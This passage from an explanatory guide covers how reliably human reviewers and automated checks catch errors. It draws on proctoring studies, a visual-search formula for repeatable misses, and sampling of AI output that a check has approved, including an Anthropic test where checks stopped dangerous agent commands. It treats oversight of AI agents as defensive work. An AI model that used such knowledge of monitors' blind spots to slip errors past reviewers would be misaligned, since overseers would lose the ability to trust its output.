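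The estimate is rough because nobody knows which genuine flags were correct, so some of those rejections may have been right. Belzak and colleagues also compared sessions from different months instead of assigning the guidelines at random. The AI had found nothing unusual in the seeded sessions, so false flags on them may have been easier to reject than the AI's own mistakes.

The rejection rates behind this average also differed widely between groups. Under the original guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of false flags against American, Canadian and French test takers, 40% of those against Indian test takers and 18% of those against Chinese test takers. Under the revised guidelines, they rejected 87% for the Western group, 58% for the Indian group and 71% for the Chinese group. Each group had only 15 to 30 sessions per study, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between the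 Western and Chinese groups in the first study was statistically significant (p < .001).

Duolingo changed the proctors' instructions but left their screens the same. Teams should therefore try clearer instructions before paying for a redesign, and introduce the two separately if they want to know which one worked.

### A second reviewer or a different display

If reviewers miss too many errors in a test, an organisation can add a second reviewer or change the display. The better choice depends on whether reviewers miss the same errors every time. Li and colleagues studied whether misses recur by showing people each search display twice and comparing the results.

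Suppose reviewers check 100 seeded errors twice and miss 30 each time. If the misses are random, about nine errors will escape both times (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If the misses are completely repeatable, the same 30 will escape. For results in between, Li and colleagues estimate the share of targets that people would miss every time as:

d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

P1 and P2 are the miss rates on the two occasions, and P12 is the share missed both times. (This d is not the d′ of signal detection theory.) If reviewers miss 20 of the 100 errors both times, d is (0.20 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.60 + 0.20), or 18%. A second check reduces the misses from 30 to 20, but a third reduces them only to about 19, and further checks cannot reduce them below 18. Once more checks barely help, the organisation should change what reviewers see.

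In the first experiment, people looked for a T among Ls, all in plain white on grey, and almost all of their misses were random. When the letters varied in brightness against a cloudy background, some misses were repeatable, mainly of faint letters. Li and colleagues then tried three ways of directing attention. Neither a dot that jumped around the display nor a square that spiralled outwards reduced misses. Putting a box around every letter reduced misses, mostly the repeatable ones, but it also slowed people down.

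The boxes did not indicate which letter was the target. A review interface could similarly outline every figure in a report, so that no figure looks safe because it is unmarked. This would help reviewers who overlook figures, but not those who read a wrong figure and believe it.

Li and colleagues showed the displays twice to the same person, so their results don't reveal whether two people miss the same targets. An organisation can test this by giving the same seeded errors to two reviewers working separately, which also prevents memory of an earlier reading from affecting the results. If the share of errors that both miss is close to P1 × P2, the product of their miss rates, a second reviewer will help a good deal. If it is close to the smaller of the two miss rates, a second reviewer will add little. The result is only a guide, because the formula treats errors as either always missed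 or missed at random, whereas real errors vary more gradually in difficulty.

If two reviewers miss many of the same errors, that doesn't prove the display is at fault, because both may lack the same knowledge. After the test, the team should show them the errors they missed, without explaining them. If the reviewers recognise an error as soon as they see it up close, a larger or more prominent display may help. If they still think it looks right, they need outside evidence or a reviewer with different expertise.

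### Automated checks and the people who review them

A more radical proposal is to let software do the checking. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, an automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands and people stopped 14%. Software also isn't affected by fatigue, so it can examine every page of a long log. A human reviewer adds little when a fixed rule can settle the question, such as whether a column adds up or a file exists. An organisation with a limited budget may prevent more harm by improving its automated checks than by improving its displays.

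But someone still has to test whether the checks work. Radiology departments face a small version of this problem because many of their monitors test the screen automatically, using a built-in light sensor and software. The American College of Radiology recommends using these tools, but not as the only test. It cites advice to compare the built-in sensor with an independent meter after every 10,000 hours of backlight use. If the two disagree by too much, staff should stop using the built-in sensor.

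Seeded errors can provide an independent measure of how well an automated check catches errors in AI output. They cover only the kinds of error somebody thought to include, so people also need to examine a random sample of the output the check has approved. This is far less work than reviewing everything, and people can do it without delaying an agent that is waiting for an answer.

The value of that sample depends on the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose 10,000 items pass a check, and reviewers examine 300 of them and find no errors. If the reviewers would have caught every error, the organisation can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the approved items, or 100, are faulty. If they catch only half of the errors in the items they examine, the limit rises to about 2%, or 200 items.
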